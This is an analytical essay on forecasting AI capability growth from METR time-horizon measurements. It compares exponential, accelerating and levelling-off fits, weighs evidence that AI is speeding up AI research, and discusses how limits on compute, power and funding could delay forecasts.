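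Hilton doubts that there is a general skill for projects of any length. A project of ten million working years might be much harder than ten projects of one million, because someone has to combine the ten results. He also rejects an infinite horizon, because every practical system sometimes fails and should fail more often on longer tasks. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that he mostly agreed about the data, which barely favor either steady or accelerating growth, and that the project's reasons for expecting acceleration were conceptual. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* adds that one common version of the argument for acceleration is close to circular. People who make it assume that superintelligence will arrive by some date and infer that growth must accelerate, but steady growth could equally mean that superintelligence is not coming on the current path.

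AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* points out that developers train models on tasks that are quick and easy to grade, and that no AI can practice founding a company a billion times. If long projects need skills that short tasks don't teach, doublings could get harder.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that growth in AI capabilities is levelling off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on June 6, 2025. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But measuring errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to the latest models, since even a tenfold error on a model with a horizon of a few seconds is less than a minute.

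We can check this curve against later readings. An S-curve of this kind reaches half of its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's readings for o3 and GPT-5 put the level in June 2025 at slightly under two hours, so the ceiling is slightly under four. The table compares the three shapes, starting the first three forecasts from GPT-5 in August 2025 and looking 15 months ahead:

| Shape | Forecast for November 2026 |
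|---|---|
| Steady, seven-month doubling | 10 hours |
| Steady, at the 135-day doubling time of 2025 (Hilton's rule) | 24 hours |
| Accelerating from the same 135 days, with d = 0.92 | 32 hours |
| Levelling off (Ge and colleagues' single S-curve) | Under 4 hours |
| METR's reading | About 40 hours |

The single S-curve failed quickly, as METR's December 2025 estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above the curve's ceiling. The accelerating curve came closest, but the gap between 24 and 32 hours is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates, so the result can't distinguish accelerating growth from steady growth.

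Ge and colleagues also offer a version of their argument that holds up better. They model ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. When several S-curves follow one another, their product can look exponential until the last one flattens. Continued growth then depends on new breakthroughs. METR's latest doubling time shows no slowdown after June 2026, but a few months of data on a new task suite are a weak test. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rival forecast, and that general point still holds even though their curve failed.

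Mathematics may become the best test of whether growth accelerates. Hilton quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that each year AI had moved on to problems that take people about ten times as long, going from five seconds to 100 minutes in three steps. At that rate, Brown expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in perhaps 2028. AI solved one in September 2026. Hilton says that a careful study confirming the acceleration would be substantial evidence against his view. But famous solutions are noticed because they succeeded, whereas a 50% time horizon requires AI to solve half of all problems of a given length. Someone who replied to Hilton found no clear acceleration in Epoch AI's mathematics index, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra.

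### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows how little the record alone can settle. Its author refitted version 1.1 of METR's data with a Bayesian model that estimates the ability of each AI, the difficulty of each task and the trend over time together. On a score for predicting held-out results, four shapes came out almost level. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon did not:

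| Trend in ability | One-month horizon (95% range) | 125-year horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (steady doubling) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
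| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves that keep rising give central dates that differ by ten months for the nearer threshold and by two and a half years for the further one. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. Fitting it to the data hardly changed the date assumed at the start, so the data contain almost no information about that date.

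A METR researcher replied that the analysis left out older models, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably best fit the whole record since 2019. The author then added the older data, and the different curve shapes still fit about equally well.

Each range in the table assumes that its shape is right, so a forecaster who picks one shape will publish too narrow a range. A better approach is to give each shape a probability and mix the distributions. Someone who gives 60% to the straight line, 30% to the power law and 10% to levelling off must leave about 10% for the threshold never being reached. The weights are a judgment, and the forecaster should publish them.

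### When AI speeds up AI research

Few older technologies have helped improve their own development. Computers are the closest precedent, since engineers use them to design better ones. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may hold only for spans of about 50 years or less. But Kurzweil's price forecasts failed because he assumed that acceleration would continue.

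Evidence from AI developers conflicts on whether AI is speeding up their progress. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report is stronger evidence because it is based on a measured trend.

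METR's study of Anthropic, by contrast, found an acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

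The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but progress in Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's twofold speed-up came in late 2025, so it may be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, a year late. Mowshowitz grants that the public models could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw the graph and found that a trend with both a jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep fit well. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

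Cotra works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace:

1. Progress comes from more compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to be four to nine times as productive.
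3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

The third step makes a runaway acceleration less likely, because AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra still thinks the gains could compound very rapidly. On a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

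So far, the industry's rate of progress has not come close to doubling again. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from about 4 months in January 2026 to 3.6 in November, which is an 11% faster rate. A doubling time that keeps shrinking at several developers without a matching rise in compute would suggest that feedback is speeding up progress.

### Limits on chips, power and money

Growth in inputs could also slow. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centers to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the 2025 figure, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). At its recent pace, AI computing capacity would double eight or nine times in the same five years. Chips will become more efficient and AI will take a larger share of the power, but those changes would have to be enormous to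 sustain that pace while total electricity use only doubles. The agency also points to slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment.

Funding may tighten sooner. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A fall in share prices does not cancel existing chip orders. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). A financial squeeze would therefore probably reduce compute only after a delay.

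### Illustration: growth in compute halves

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that growth in training compute slows in December 2026 from 5-fold a year to 2.2-fold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. The threshold is a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, and the current horizon is 40 hours. For naive compute extrapolation, suppose also that reaching the threshold requires a training run of 10^28 FLOP, a figure invented for this example, and that the largest run today uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

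| Method | Date if growth continues | Date if growth halves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based law | August 2028 | August 2028 | None |
| Production-based law, with compute as the driver | August 2028 | April 2030 | 20 months |
| Half time, half compute | August 2028 | March 2029 | 7 months |
| Naive compute extrapolation | October 2028 | August 2030 | 22 months |
| Same, with algorithms improving 3-fold a year | January 2028 | July 2028 | 6 months |

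Naive compute extrapolation and the production-based law both double the wait, while the time-based law does not include compute. The last row moves less because better algorithms continue to bring the capability closer. But its delay is probably too short, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms and would find them more slowly with less of it.

The slowdown also doubles the effect of an error in the compute requirement. Without better algorithms, a tenfold error moves the naive date by 2.9 years instead of 1.4 years.

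A slowdown in compute growth would show up in chip sales within a few quarters, but later in time-horizon measurements. If the horizon's growth rate halved along with compute's, the change would be only about one standard error after a full year, assuming three earlier years at the faster rate and a K of 0.93. A forecaster who uses a time-based law should therefore also track compute, and switch to a compute-based or mixed forecast when compute growth changes, without waiting for the capability trend to bend.
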